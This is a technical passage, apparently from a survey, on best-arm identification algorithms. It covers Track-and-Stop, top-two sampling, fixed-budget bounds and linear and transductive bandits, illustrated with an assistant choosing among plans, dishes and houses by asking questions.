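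Poiani and colleagues proved the first bound for Track-and-Stop that holds at any fixed δ. Their proof requires a small change to the algorithm, except when answers are Gaussian. The bound includes a term of 10K⁴, which is 100,000 queries for ten options. They regard this term as a by-product of the proof, and Track-and-Stop does need far fewer queries in simulations. The theory therefore does not yet explain why the algorithm works as well as it does at ordinary error rates.

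The computed shares jump around early on, especially when the leader changes, which makes proofs difficult. Barrier and colleagues designed a steadier method, Exploration-Biased Sampling. It computes the shares for all the values that its confidence intervals still allow, and uses the ones that give the least-sampled option the most. As long as all the intervals overlap, it samples every option equally. They proved a bound for this method at fixed, sufficiently small δ, but the extra exploration requires more queries. In the problem in the table, it needed about 20% more than Track-and-Stop at δ = 10% and 8% more at 0.001%.

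Every method needs some queries beyond T* log(1/δ). A learner needs extra queries because it does not know the gaps in advance. Yao and colleagues worked out how many, and T* leaves them out because their number does not grow with log(1/δ). T* also applies only to learners that decide when to stop, and does not give the lowest error achievable with a fixed budget.

Track-and-Stop can also fail to be asymptotically optimal when more than one answer is correct. Suppose two plans tie for first place and the assistant may recommend either. Confirming each plan requires a different division of the queries. As the plan with the highest estimate changes, Track-and-Stop switches between these divisions, and its overall shares can settle on a mixture that is ideal for neither plan. Rémy Degenne and Wouter Koolen's variant, Sticky Track-and-Stop, fixes an order for the possible answers beforehand and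 works towards the first one that, given the remaining uncertainty, could still be the easiest to confirm. Once the estimates are accurate enough, this choice stops changing, and the variant is asymptotically optimal even when several answers are correct.

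## How does top-two sampling choose the next query?

Before each query, top-two sampling picks a leader, the option that currently looks best, and a challenger, an option that might be better, then asks about one of them. Track-and-Stop recomputes each option's ideal share of the queries after every answer. Top-two rules mostly skip that calculation, but their queries still end up close to the ideal proportions. Russo (2016) developed the method in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* by fixing a weakness of Thompson sampling, a popular bandit algorithm.

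### Why Thompson sampling slows down

In Thompson sampling, the learner asks about each option with a probability equal to that option's chance of being the best, given the answers so far. To do this, the learner draws one random value for each option from its posterior distribution, which combines the learner's initial beliefs with the answers, and asks about the option with the highest draw. If the learner starts with no opinion and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the posterior for an option with n answers is a normal distribution centered on their average, with standard deviation 1/√n.

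Suppose an assistant is choosing among three weekend plans. Plan A averages 7.0 over ten answers, plan B averages 6.4 over ten, and plan C averages 6.0 over two. Plan A has about an 83% probability of being the best, B about 8% and C about 9%. C has the lowest average but is slightly more likely than B to be the best, because its value is more uncertain after only two answers.

Thompson sampling would therefore direct 83% of its queries to A, although an assistant that only has to choose a plan mostly needs to know more about B and C. The problem grows with confidence, and once A is 95% likely to be best, only one query in twenty goes to another plan. Russo's results imply that the posterior probability of a wrong choice then falls only polynomially with the number of queries, whereas a good method makes it fall exponentially.

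Russo simulated five options with success rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Thompson sampling needed over 60% more queries than its top-two version to reach 95% confidence in the best option, and over 250% more to reach 99% confidence.

### Drawing a leader and a challenger

Top-two Thompson sampling chooses each query as follows:

1. Draw a value for every option from its posterior. The option with the highest draw is the leader.
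2. With probability β, ask about the leader.
3. Otherwise, draw new values for all the options, and keep redrawing until a different option comes out on top. Ask about that option, the challenger.

With β = 1/2, the assistant would ask about plan A roughly half the time, plan B a little under a quarter of the time, and plan C a little over a quarter.

As the learner becomes certain of the best option, that option's share of the queries approaches β. The rest go to the rivals. A rival that has received more queries than it needs looks clearly worse under the posterior, so a redraw rarely selects it. The learner queries other rivals instead until the evidence against them is equally strong, which is what the ideal division requires.

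In Russo's simulation, when the posterior probability of the best option reached 99.9%, top-two sampling had gathered about equal evidence against each of the four others. Equal sampling had gathered far more evidence against the worst option than against the runner-up, and it needed more than twice as many queries to reach the same confidence.

### How often to ask about the leader

Russo proved that, for any fixed β, no method that gives the best option a share β can make the posterior probability of error fall faster in the long run. The corresponding characteristic time, T*_β, comes from the same formula as T*, with the best option's share fixed. For Gaussian noise,

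1/T*_β = max over shares with w_b = β of min over rivals j of Δ_j² / (2(1/β + 1/w_j)).

T* is the smallest value of T*_β over all β, so a poor choice of β permanently wastes queries. Setting β to 1/2 requires at most twice as many queries as the best β. Changing the best option's share from its ideal value to one half, and scaling the rivals' ideal shares to fill the other half, leaves every share at least half its ideal size. Evidence against every rival therefore grows at least half as fast as under the ideal division.

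The loss is often much smaller. For the ten plans (one worth 7.0, one worth 6.9 and eight worth 6.5), the ideal share for the best plan is 46%, and using 50% raises the characteristic time only from 865 to about 870. But with ten options and equal gaps of 0.1, the ideal share is 25%, and using 50% raises the time from 3,200 to 4,000, which is no better than equal sampling. For K options with equal gaps, the ratio of the time at 50% to the time at the ideal share is 2K/(1 + √(K−1))², which is 1.67 for a hundred options and approaches 2 as K grows.

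Russo also showed how to learn the ideal β by periodically solving for the best division, but considered this too complex for such a simple method. *Dual-Directed Algorithm Design for Efficient Pure Exploration* (2023) offers a simpler rule, information-directed selection. If the leader has N_b answers and the challenger has N_c, the learner asks about the leader with probability N_c/(N_b + N_c). For example, if plan A is the leader with ten answers and plan C is the challenger with two, the assistant asks about A one time in six. If the challenger is plan B, which also has ten answers, it asks about A half the time.

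A short calculation shows why this works. Suppose the shares have settled, and rival j is the challenger in a fraction p_j of the rounds. Its share is then w_j = p_j w_b/(w_b + w_j). In the same rounds the leader receives p_j w_j/(w_b + w_j), which equals w_j²/w_b. Adding up over the rivals gives

w_b² = Σ w_j².

The ideal division satisfies the same equation, so information-directed selection reaches the optimal rate for Gaussian noise without a β to tune. Barrier and colleagues use Newton's method to solve this equation in a form in which the terms 1/(rΔ_j² − 1)² are the squared ratios of each rival's share to the best option's.

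*Optimal Top-Two Method for Best Arm Identification and Fluid Analysis* (Bandyopadhyay, Juneja and Agrawal, 2024) enforces the condition more directly, using an index g that equals Σ (N_j/N_b)² − 1 for Gaussian noise. If g is positive, the leader has too few answers and the learner asks about it. If g is negative, the learner asks about the challenger. For the three plans, g is 1 + 0.04 − 1 = 0.04, so the next question would be about A.

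### Choosing the challenger without redrawing

Redrawing gets slower as the learner becomes more certain. If the leader wins all but one draw in a million, finding a challenger takes a million draws on average. In 2020, Shang and colleagues proposed a shortcut that still draws the leader at random but takes as challenger the rival with the least evidence against it. They measure this evidence by Z from Track-and-Stop's stopping test, which the top-two literature calls the transportation cost. The posterior probability that a rival beats the leader is roughly exp(−Z), so redrawing would pick the rival with the smallest Z most often. The learner already computes Z for each rival to decide when to stop.

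The table shows four rounds for the three plans. The leader is the plan with the highest average. The assistant alternates between challenger and leader, which corresponds to β = 1/2.

| Round | Evidence for A over B | Evidence for A over C | Challenger | Query | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | C | C | 6 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.15 | B | A | 7 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 1.18 | B | B | 8 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1.18 | B | A | 8 |
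| Afterwards | 0.83 | 1.41 | B | | |

In round 1, C's score equals its previous average, but the evidence against C still rises because the average is now more reliable, and B becomes the challenger. B's surprisingly good score in round 3 weakens the case for A, so B remains the challenger. After four rounds, the weakest evidence is 0.83. With δ at 5%, it would have to reach about 4.4 to stop, even under the lower threshold that Barrier and colleagues used in their simulations.

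In *Top Two Algorithms Revisited*, Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues (2022) analysed six combinations of leader and challenger rules. They proved that all six need about T*_β log(1/δ) queries as δ goes to zero, for any answers within a known range, if no two options have the same value. They also tested the rules on 1,000 random problems with ten options, yes-or-no answers and δ at 1%. Sampling all options equally took about three times as many queries as their better top-two rules, and a standard method based on confidence intervals took about twice as many.

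One of the six, which involves no randomness, did badly despite its guarantee. It always takes the option with the highest average as leader and the rival with the least evidence against it as challenger. Suppose the best option is worth 1, two others are worth 0.8 each, and the best option's first score happens to be −2. Once the leader has many answers, the evidence against the best option is about 2.8²/2 = 3.9. The evidence separating the other two usually stays below 1, however many answers they receive, because their values are equal. The learner can keep querying those two for a very long time without querying the best option again.

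Drawing the leader at random lets the learner return to the best option, whose posterior is so wide after one answer that it still comes out highest in about one draw in 400. Jourdan and colleagues also tested a penalty that adds log N_j to the evidence against each rival j, where N_j is the number of answers about that rival. In the example, the penalty would send the learner back to the best option after a few dozen answers about each of the tied pair. With either remedy, the rules performed well in their tests, including one with two tied runners-up.

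Jourdan and Degenne (2022), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of a UCB-based Top Two Algorithm*, took this failure as evidence that a design can have flaws that guarantees for vanishing δ don't reveal. Their rule makes the leader the option with the highest upper confidence limit, so an option with few answers can lead even if its average isn't the highest. They proved the first bound for a top-two method that holds at any δ, and it requires only that the best option be unique. The bound is loose because its main term is twice T*_{1/2} log(1/δ) and a term independent of δ grows slightly faster than H. In 5,000 random Gaussian problems with ten options and δ at 10%, the rule did about as well as other top-two methods and slightly better than Track-and-Stop.

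The leader–challenger scheme also works with other measures of evidence. *Optimal Best Arm Identification under Differential Privacy* (Jourdan and Azize, 2025) adapts it to studies whose published results must reveal little about any one participant. For small δ, the adapted version needs fewer than eight times as many queries as the lower bound for private methods.

### When the number of queries is fixed

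Rare bad luck matters much more when the budget is fixed. If one run in a thousand gets stuck, the average number of queries may hardly change, but the probability of error cannot fall much below one in a thousand until the budget is large enough for the learner to escape.

Komiyama, Jang and Honda (2026) demonstrated the problem for two top-two rules in *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification*. One rule draws its leader at random, and the other always picks the option with the highest average as leader. They used 40 options with Gaussian noise of variance 1. One option was worth 1, two were worth 0.8 and the other 37 were worth 0, so the runners-up were tied as in the example above. They ran each method 10,000 times with budgets of 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 queries.

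If the error fell exponentially, a tenfold increase in the budget would multiply log(1/error) by ten. From 2,000 to 20,000 queries, log(1/error) grew only 1.9-fold with the random leader and 1.2-fold with the highest-average leader. Several methods designed for fixed budgets made no mistakes in 10,000 runs with the two larger budgets.

The random-leader rule did better with smaller budgets. Komiyama and colleagues also compared the methods on ten problems with forty options, using budgets at which the best method erred between 1% and 10% of the time. They scored each method by H log(1/error)/T on its worst problem, where T is the budget and higher scores are better. The random-leader rule scored 0.40, compared with 0.54 for their best method, 0.46 for a standard elimination method, 0.18 for the highest-average rule and 0.16 for equal sampling. The random leader is therefore a reasonable choice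 for an assistant that can ask only a few questions, even though its error falls slowly in the long run.

No fixed-budget method is best for every set of values. *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) compares adaptive methods with a fixed division of queries chosen by someone who already knows the values. With three or more options, every adaptive method does worse than this benchmark on some problem. According to Goldberger's formula for Gaussian noise, matching the benchmark's very small error in the worst case requires at least 1.17 times its budget with three options and 1.8 times with ten.

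A learner can also convert a fixed-confidence method to a fixed budget. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) describes a procedure that splits the budget into stages. It runs the method with a very small δ in the first stage and a larger one in each later stage. If the method stops by itself in an early stage, the small δ makes an error unlikely. The conversion increases the required budget by at most a logarithmic factor.

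### Asking a person to compare the two

Top-two sampling selects a pair of options but asks about only one of them. When querying a person, it seems natural to show both and ask which is better, as the reply-selection system of Pădurean and colleagues does. This still tests the leader against its most plausible rival. Each comparison tends to add evidence about that pair, until another rival becomes harder to rule out.

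When each query compares two options, the learner no longer has to choose β, because both options are involved. But a rating of the leader helps to separate it from every rival, whereas comparing it with B does not by itself reveal anything about C. Suppose each comparison gave the numerical difference between two options, with the noise of two separate ratings. With two options, the learner would need half as many comparisons as ratings. With ten options and equal gaps of 0.1, comparing the leader with each rival would have a characteristic time of 3,600, against 3,200 for ratings. When the gaps are equal, ratings need fewer queries if there are seven or more options. For the ten plans with one close runner-up, comparisons would have the lower characteristic time, 528 against 865 for ratings. Real answers usually give only the preferred option, so they carry less information than the numerical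 differences used in these calculations.

An assistant could also show both plans and ask for a rating of each. This resembles LUCB, an older method that queries both the leader and the challenger in every round. Jourdan and Degenne note that LUCB has a better guarantee than their own rule when the gaps are very small, but that its queries do not converge to the best proportions. In their experiments, LUCB needed clearly more queries than top-two sampling.

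When ratings and comparisons are both available, the assistant must also choose between them. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *A Simple and General Approach to top-k Selection*, argue that top-two rules and similar methods have no clear way to do this when the two differ in cost and reliability. They favour methods that choose each batch of questions by minimising an estimate of the remaining loss, which can account for those differences.

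A more basic difficulty is that people tend to repeat their first answer. For the ten plans with one close runner-up, the assistant would compare the same two plans about 1,200 times at δ = 5%, even by the generous calculation above. To learn more about that pair, it needs to ask different questions whose answers also give information about the difference between the two plans. It can do this only if the plans have something in common with other things it can ask about.

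## What changes when options share features?

In the linear reward model, options share features, and an option with feature vector x has value xᵀθ, the inner product of x and the vector θ of the person's d unknown weights. A query about x returns this value plus noise of variance 1, so every answer gives information about the same d weights.

### Learning about one dish from two others

The dinner menu from the start had a lentil soup at (−0.8, 1), a tofu dish at (0.9, 1) and a chicken curry at (0.9, −1), where the features are spiciness and plant-based protein. Suppose the assistant asks for one rating of the tofu and one of the curry. The sum of the two scores estimates 1.8 times the weight on spiciness, and the tofu score minus the curry score estimates twice the weight on protein. The assistant can then use these weights to estimate the soup's value without asking about it. That estimate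 has a variance of 0.90, slightly lower than the variance of 1 from rating the soup directly.

With more answers than features, the learner uses least squares, which picks the weights that make the sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible. For queries x₁, …, xₙ with answers r₁, …, rₙ, the estimate is

θ̂ = A⁻¹ Σ xₜrₜ, where A = Σ xₜxₜᵀ.

The d × d matrix A measures how thoroughly the queries cover each direction in feature space. The estimated value of an option x has variance xᵀA⁻¹x. A choice between x and x′ depends on their difference in value, and the estimate of that difference has variance yᵀA⁻¹y, where y = x − x′. A does not depend on the answers, so the learner can calculate these variances for a fixed list of queries before asking any of them.

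After one rating each of the tofu and the curry, the estimated difference between the soup and the tofu has variance 1.78, compared with 2 after one rating each of the soup and the tofu. The assistant can therefore compare the soup with the tofu slightly more precisely by asking about the curry instead of the soup, even though this diner would never order the curry.

If each option has a single feature that no other option has, A is a diagonal matrix of query counts. The variance of the estimated difference between options a and b is then 1/N_a + 1/N_b, as in the earlier sections.

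### Designs for values and designs for differences

Statisticians use the word "design" for an allocation of queries that they fix before seeing any answers. If a share λ_x of the queries goes to x, then after n queries A = nA(λ), where A(λ) = Σ λ_x xxᵀ, and the variance of a difference is yᵀA(λ)⁻¹y/n.

The G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any option's estimated value. The average of xᵀA(λ)⁻¹x over the design's queries is always d, the number of features, so its largest value cannot be less than d. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the best design makes it exactly d. After n queries, no option's estimated value therefore has a variance above d/n, compared with K/n when K unrelated options are sampled equally. For a menu of 1,000 dishes with two features, the largest variance is 500 times smaller than if the dishes were treated as unrelated.

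The standard error of a difference is at most the sum of the two options' standard errors, so its variance is at most 4d/n. To identify the best option, the learner needs this variance to be small compared with Δmin², which takes on the order of d/Δmin² queries, up to logarithmic factors. Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014) proved a guarantee of this form for G-optimal sampling in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors, because the linear model includes the case of d unrelated options with equal gaps.

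The G-optimal criterion measures uncertainty about each option's value, but in many problems the learner only needs to know how the values differ. Suppose two options have only one feature, the first in amount 1 and the second in amount 0.99. After n queries about the first, the estimate of its value has variance 1/n, but the estimated difference between the two has variance 0.01²/n. The true gap is 0.01 times the size of the person's weight on the feature, so dividing the variance by the squared gap cancels the 0.01. The learner only has to find out whether the person likes or dislikes the feature, and this gets no harder as the options get closer. Soare and colleagues use a similar example to show that the G-optimal criterion can overstate the relevant uncertainty by an arbitrarily large factor.

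The XY design minimises the largest variance of any estimated difference in value between two options. A feature that every option has to the same degree cancels out of these differences, so uncertainty about its weight does not affect the quantity being minimised.

### The hardness of a linear problem

The XY design still treats all pairs alike, including pairs of poor options. A learner who knew θ would compare only the best option with each rival, and would tolerate larger errors where the gap between them is larger. In Soare and colleagues' geometric description, the values of θ for which a given option is best form a cone, and together these cones fill the space. The learner can stop once every plausible θ lies in the same cone, so its queries should shrink the plausible region fastest in the direction of the nearest cone boundaries.

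The change-of-measure argument from the section on lower bounds turns this into a formula. Let y_j be the features of the best option minus those of rival j, so that the gap Δ_j is y_jᵀθ. Under an alternative θ′, a query about x contributes (xᵀ(θ − θ′))²/2 of evidence on average. With shares λ, the rate per query is

(θ − θ′)ᵀA(λ)(θ − θ′)/2.

For rival j to catch up, θ′ must satisfy y_jᵀθ′ = 0. Among all such alternatives, the hardest to rule out differs from θ in the direction A(λ)⁻¹y_j, and the rate of evidence against it is Δ_j²/(2y_jᵀA(λ)⁻¹y_j). As before, the best shares maximise the lowest rate, which gives the linear hardness

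ψ* = min over λ of max over rivals j of y_jᵀA(λ)⁻¹y_j/Δ_j²,

and the characteristic time is T* = 2ψ*. Jedra and Proutiere (2020), in *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, credit the corresponding lower bound, T* kl(1 − δ, δ) expected queries, to Marta Soare's doctoral thesis.

Soare and colleagues show that ψ* is never more than 4d/Δmin². When options share no features, ψ* lies between H + 1/Δmin² and twice that sum. For the ten weekend plans with one close runner-up, ψ* is 432 and H + 1/Δmin² is 232.

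### A benchmark where a poor option is the best query

ψ* can also be far below 4d/Δmin². Soare and colleagues built a test problem that has since become the standard benchmark. It has d + 1 options. The first d are e₁ to e_d, where e_i has feature i in amount 1 and nothing else. The last is

x′ = cos(0.01)e₁ + sin(0.01)e₂,

which is almost the same as e₁ but has about 0.01 of the second feature. The true weights are θ = 2e₁, so the person cares only about the first feature. Option e₁ is worth 2, x′ is worth 1.9999 and the others are worth 0. The smallest gap is about 0.0001, and its square is about 10⁻⁸.

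A method designed for unrelated options would discard e₂ to e_d early and then split its queries evenly between e₁ and x′. After n such queries, the estimated difference between the two has variance (1/0.5 + 1/0.5)/n = 4/n. Dividing 4 by the squared gap gives 4 × 10⁸, which corresponds to about 2.4 billion queries at δ = 5%.

Now write the difference in terms of the features:

e₁ − x′ ≈ 0.00005e₁ − 0.01e₂.

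Almost all the uncertainty comes from the second weight. Asking about x′ reveals this weight only faintly, because x′ contains so little of the second feature. Option e₂ contains a hundred times as much. If 99.5% of the queries go to e₂ and 0.5% to e₁, the variance per query is

0.00005²/0.005 + 0.01²/0.995 ≈ 0.0001,

and the ratio is about 10⁴. The other options are so far behind that ruling them out takes a negligible share of the queries. So ψ* is about 10⁴, and at δ = 5% the limit T* log(1/δ) is about 60,000 queries, which is 40,000 times fewer than with the two contenders alone.

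Option e₂ is worth nothing to this person, and the learner could discard it as a choice almost at once, but it is by far the best option to ask about. Elimination and top-two sampling, as described earlier, query only options that might still win, so they would miss it. With shared features, the learner has to keep two lists, one of options that could still be best and one of useful queries.

The reduction in queries relies heavily on the linear model. The learner measures the effect of a full unit of the second feature and assumes that a hundredth of a unit has a hundredth of the effect, so it never measures the difference between e₁ and x′ precisely. If the person's actual reward for x′ differed from the linear formula by 0.0002, the learner could become very confident in the wrong option. Comparing e₁ and x′ directly would avoid this error but take billions of queries. Few real choices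 depend on a gap of 0.0001, but the same trade-off arises whenever an assistant learns about a mild version of something by asking about a strong one.

### Why the best shares cannot be fixed in advance

The formula for ψ* contains θ twice because θ determines both which option is best and how large the gaps are. If θ were 2e₃ in the benchmark, option e₃ would be worth 2 and all the others 0, so the learner would have no reason to concentrate on e₂.

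*Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (Fiez, Jain and colleagues, 2019) shows that a learner who knew the ideal shares could fix them in advance and come within a factor of order log K of the lower bound. But the learner doesn't know them. The paper gives an example with d/2 pairs of nearly identical options. In each pair, the first option is e_i and the second is e_i plus a small amount of a feature that no other option has. Only queries about a pair's own members can separate them. A static learner has to ask about every pair as if it contained the best option, which takes on the order of (d/γ) log(1/δ) queries, where γ is the squared gap within a pair. Yet for each θ in the example, ψ* is only of order d + 1/γ. When the gap is small, the static learner therefore needs more queries than the lower bound by a factor of order d.

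The XY design is worse by about this much in the benchmark. With five features, it allocates about a fifth of the queries to e₂ instead of 99.5%, so its ratio of variance to squared gap is about 5 × 10⁴, five times ψ*. That ratio is still 8,000 times better than the one from querying only the two contenders.

### Adapting in phases

A learner that adapts its queries to the answers needs wider error bounds than one that follows a fixed list. With a fixed list, the error of an estimated difference is at most its standard error times a factor that grows with √log(K²/δ). The standard bound for adaptive queries covers errors in all d directions at once and can be wider by a factor of √d. Since the number of queries needed grows with the square of the width, this could cancel the whole benefit of adapting.

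Soare and colleagues avoided the extra factor with XY-Adaptive, which works in phases. Within a phase, the queries follow an XY design for the differences between the options still in contention. The phase ends when the largest variance among those differences falls to a set fraction of its level in the previous phase, a tenth in their experiments. The learner then estimates θ from that phase's answers alone, discards every option that another one clearly beats, and computes a new design. Discarded options can still be used as queries. Apart from constants and logarithms, the method needs at most as many queries as the larger of two benchmarks. The first is the number needed by an oracle, a learner that chooses its queries knowing θ. The second is the number the static XY design needs to settle all comparisons between options that are not best. Soare and colleagues give no explicit formula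 for the second.

Published test results for XY-Adaptive differ sharply. In the simulations of Soare and colleagues, it came close to the oracle on the benchmark, and its advantage over the static designs grew with d. Xu, Honda and Sugiyama (2017), in *Fully adaptive algorithm for pure exploration in linear bandits*, found it much worse than the static XY design on the same problem. In their tests, it narrowed the options to e₁ and x′ within a few phases, then spent a phase asking only about e₁, e₂ and x′. Those answers gave no information about the other options, and the algorithm had not kept its earlier answers, so every option became a candidate again. Fiez and colleagues give the likely explanation, which is that the algorithm as written reconsiders every option after each phase, while the original simulations eliminated options permanently. With permanent elimination, it performed well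 in their tests too, nearly matching their own elimination method, RAGE.

*Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits with Linear Dimension Dependency* (Tao, Blanco and Zhou, 2018) presents ALBA, which also eliminates options in phases but replaces least squares with a randomised estimator built on the G-optimal design. The number of queries it needs is roughly the sum of 1/Δ² over only the d smallest gaps, so a long list of poor options adds little. Fiez and colleagues object that this sum can count the same work several times. If the closest rivals are all copies of one option, ruling out one copy rules out the rest, but the sum includes a term for each. ALBA also chooses queries to estimate the options' values instead of the differences between them, and it did worst of the adaptive methods in their benchmark test.

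The top d options also matter when the budget is fixed. Yang and Tan (2021) designed OD-LinBAI for that setting. It uses G-optimal designs, and its error bound depends only on the gaps of those d options.

### Choosing a leader, a challenger and a third option to ask about

Xu and colleagues proposed LinGapE, which adapts after every answer and never discards an option. Its leader is the option with the highest estimated value, and its challenger is the option that could beat the leader by the widest margin, given the uncertainty about their difference. This resembles top-two sampling, except that LinGapE then asks about whichever option most reduces the variance of the estimated difference between leader and challenger.

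The uncertainty that matters is about the difference between two options' values, as one of their examples shows. The options are (−10, 10), (−9, 10) and (−1, 0), and the learner is nearly sure that the first weight is −1 but only guesses that the second is about 0. The estimated values are 10, 9 and 1. The second option almost certainly can't beat the first, even though its value is high and very uncertain, because the two differ only in the first feature, whose weight the learner is nearly sure of. The third option can win if the second weight turns out to be below −0.9.

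LinGapE can choose the query that would reduce the variance most. In a second version, it writes the difference y as a weighted sum of options, keeping the sum of the absolute weights as small as possible, and queries each option in proportion to its absolute weight. For e₁ and x′, this gives 0.5% for e₁ and 99.5% for e₂, the same shares as before. The proven guarantee covers the second version and is within a factor of order K of the oracle's hardness, or within a constant factor if only one rival is close.

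The table shows how many queries each option received in an example with five features and δ = 5%. The oracle of Soare and colleagues chooses its queries using the true value of θ.

| Option | True value | Static XY design | LinGapE | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 2 | 1,298,590 | 2,133 | 13,646 |
| e₂ | 0 | 2,546,604 | 428,889 | 2,728,606 |
| e₃, e₄ and e₅ together | 0 | 7,639,998 | 86 | 204 |
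| x′ | 1.9999 | 1,273,742 | 11 | 1 |
| Total | | 12,758,934 | 431,119 | 2,742,457 |

LinGapE learned to divide its queries in almost exactly the same proportions as the oracle, and it finished with less than a sixth as many. The oracle has better information but a cruder test for when to stop. LinGapE's confidence bound is wider than the oracle's in the worst case, but it tightens when most queries point in one direction, as they do here. Even so, LinGapE used about seven times the limit of 60,000 queries.

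### Aiming for the ideal shares

Two later methods aim at T* directly. Jedra and Proutiere extended Track-and-Stop to the linear model, using least-squares estimates. Forced exploration now needs only d options whose features together cover every direction, instead of all K. The learner can also recompute the shares rarely, for example after 2, 4, 8 and 16 queries and so on, and keep the guarantee for small δ. Jedra and Proutiere describe the method as asymptotically optimal, although their theorems state the limit only up to a constant factor.

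Their stopping threshold depends on the number of features but not on the number of options. In a test with two features and δ = 5%, the method needed between 425 and 460 queries on average, whether there were 1,000 options or 10,000. An oracle that knew θ, but whose threshold depended on the number of options, needed 476 queries with 1,000 options and 565 with 10,000. As with LinGapE, the method needed fewer queries than the oracle, despite not knowing θ, because its stopping test was better.

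*Gamification of Pure Exploration for Linear Bandits* (Degenne, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) introduces LinGame, an algorithm that plays the game between shares and alternatives one move at a time instead of computing the ideal shares. Each round, it finds the alternative that the current shares are slowest to rule out, then shifts the shares towards queries that would count against that alternative. Because θ is unknown, LinGame credits each query with the most evidence it could plausibly provide. The paper proves that the number of queries approaches T* log(1/δ) as δ goes to zero, provided that the learner knows an upper limit on the size of θ.

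Degenne and colleagues tested LinGame on an easier version of the benchmark, with two features, an angle of 0.1 and θ = e₁. At δ = 1%, it used 7,135 queries on average, of which 5,119 (72%) were about e₂, compared with an ideal share of 95%. The small-δ estimate, T* log(1/δ), is about 4,100 queries, which is again too low at an ordinary error rate. Part of the excess comes from the stopping rule, which guards against errors in every direction, including directions that don't affect the choice. Actual error rates were reported to be orders of magnitude below δ. In another version of the benchmark, LinGapE did slightly better than LinGame, although nobody had proved it asymptotically optimal.

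Shared features only partly solve the problem of people who repeat their first answer. The assistant no longer has to compare the same two plans 1,200 times, but the ideal allocations still tend to concentrate on very few queries. In the tests of Jedra and Proutiere, the computed allocations covered only five or six options on average, out of as many as 10,000. An assistant could vary its questions by substituting options with similar features, and would lose little efficiency if the list has enough similar options.

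The list may also lack the right question. The benchmark is easy only because e₂ is one of the options. Without it, only e₁ and x′ carry information about the second weight, and the ratio returns to 4 × 10⁸.

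## What if the questions one can ask are not the options one chooses among?

In the benchmark from the last section, option e₂ was worthless to the person but made by far the best question. Asking about it would have been just as useful if it had not been an option. Fiez and colleagues generalized this case as the transductive linear bandit, in which the learner has a set X of queries and a set Z of options, all described by the same features. The answer to query x has expected value xᵀθ, and option z is worth zᵀθ, with the same unknown weights θ. The learner must name the best option in Z with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few queries from X as possible.

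Fiez and colleagues give the example of a bartender who wants to recommend an expensive whisky but lets the patron taste only affordable ones, so the queries are a small subset of the options. In drug discovery there may be more queries than options, because a laboratory can test doses that would be unsafe for patients, and those tests may help predict which approved dose works best. Someone buying a house chooses among houses but may answer questions about single attributes, such as school quality or distance to work, in which case the queries and options don't overlap.

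In the earlier *Active Learning via Transductive Experimental Design*, Yu, Bi and Tresp (2006) pick the measurements that minimize the average variance of predictions for a known set of cases. One of their tests was designing a questionnaire to learn preferences. The whole questionnaire can be prepared in advance, but they choose its questions to predict every case well, including cases that could never be the best.

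### How the available questions set the difficulty

The formula for the linear hardness ψ* needs only one change. The matrix A(λ) = Σ λ_x xxᵀ now runs over the queries in X, while the differences are between options in Z. With z* as the best option and Δ_z as the gap of rival z,

ψ* = min over λ of max over rivals z of (z* − z)ᵀA(λ)⁻¹(z* − z)/Δ_z².

For Gaussian noise, every reliable learner needs an expected number of queries of at least

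E[τ] ≥ 2ψ* log(1/(2.4δ)).

Fiez and colleagues state this bound without the factor 2. Their proof takes the evidence from one answer to be (xᵀ(θ − θ′))², which is twice the correct value for Gaussian noise of variance 1. The bound with the factor 2 is stronger and agrees with the convention T* = 2ψ*.

An extra query can lower ψ* but never raise it, because the learner can ignore it. This is why testing unsafe doses can help. Weaker queries require more samples. If the affordable whiskies had every flavour of the expensive ones at half strength, each entry of A(λ) would be a quarter as large, and the bartender would need four times as many tastings. If the best option differs from a rival only in a feature that no query measures, ψ* is infinite and no number of answers will settle the choice. Fiez and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the queries cover every direction in feature space.

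When only one difference y matters, LinGapE's rule gives the best allocation: write y as a weighted sum of the query vectors, with the smallest possible total of absolute weights, and query each vector in proportion to its absolute weight. By Elfving's theorem, the smallest achievable variance factor, yᵀA(λ)⁻¹y, is the square of that total.

### Ten attributes and two houses

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two houses described by ten attributes, and an assistant can ask the buyer to rate any single attribute, with some noise in each rating. Only the first house has a garden, and only the second has a garage. They are identical in the other eight attributes, and the first is worth 0.5 more to the buyer.

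The difference between the houses is +1 garden and −1 garage, so the absolute weights add up to 2 and the best variance factor is 4. The assistant reaches it by splitting its queries equally between the garden and the garage. Dividing 4 by the squared gap gives ψ* = 16, and T* log(1/δ) is about 96 queries at δ = 5%. If the assistant splits its queries equally among all ten attributes, each of the two that matter gets a tenth of them. The variance factor is then 10 + 10 = 20, and the assistant needs about 480 queries.

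| Allocation | Share for garden and garage | Variance factor | Queries at δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted at the difference | 100% | 4 | 96 |
| Uniform | 20% | 20 | 480 |
| Smallest average variance of the two houses' values | 15% | 26.6 | 640 |

The last row gives the allocation under the criterion of Yu and colleagues, assuming both houses have all eight of the other attributes. This allocation does even worse than the uniform one, because 85% of its queries go to the shared attributes.

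With only two options, the targeted allocation doesn't depend on the answers, so the assistant could set it before asking anything. It needs fewer questions only because it knows which houses are on offer. But it learns nothing about the other eight attributes, which could matter if a third house came up for sale.

Asking for ratings of the two houses would also give a variance factor of 4. If the houses differed by one unit in each of six attributes, attribute questions would have a factor of 36, and direct ratings would need a ninth as many queries. Asking about attributes is therefore efficient only when the options differ in few of them, or when the assistant can ask about larger amounts of the attributes than the options contain.

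As in the benchmark, such indirect questions rely completely on the linear model. If the first house's garden faces a motorway, making the house worth 0.6 less than the model predicts from its attributes, more answers about gardens in general would only make the assistant more confident in the wrong house.

### RAGE, round by round

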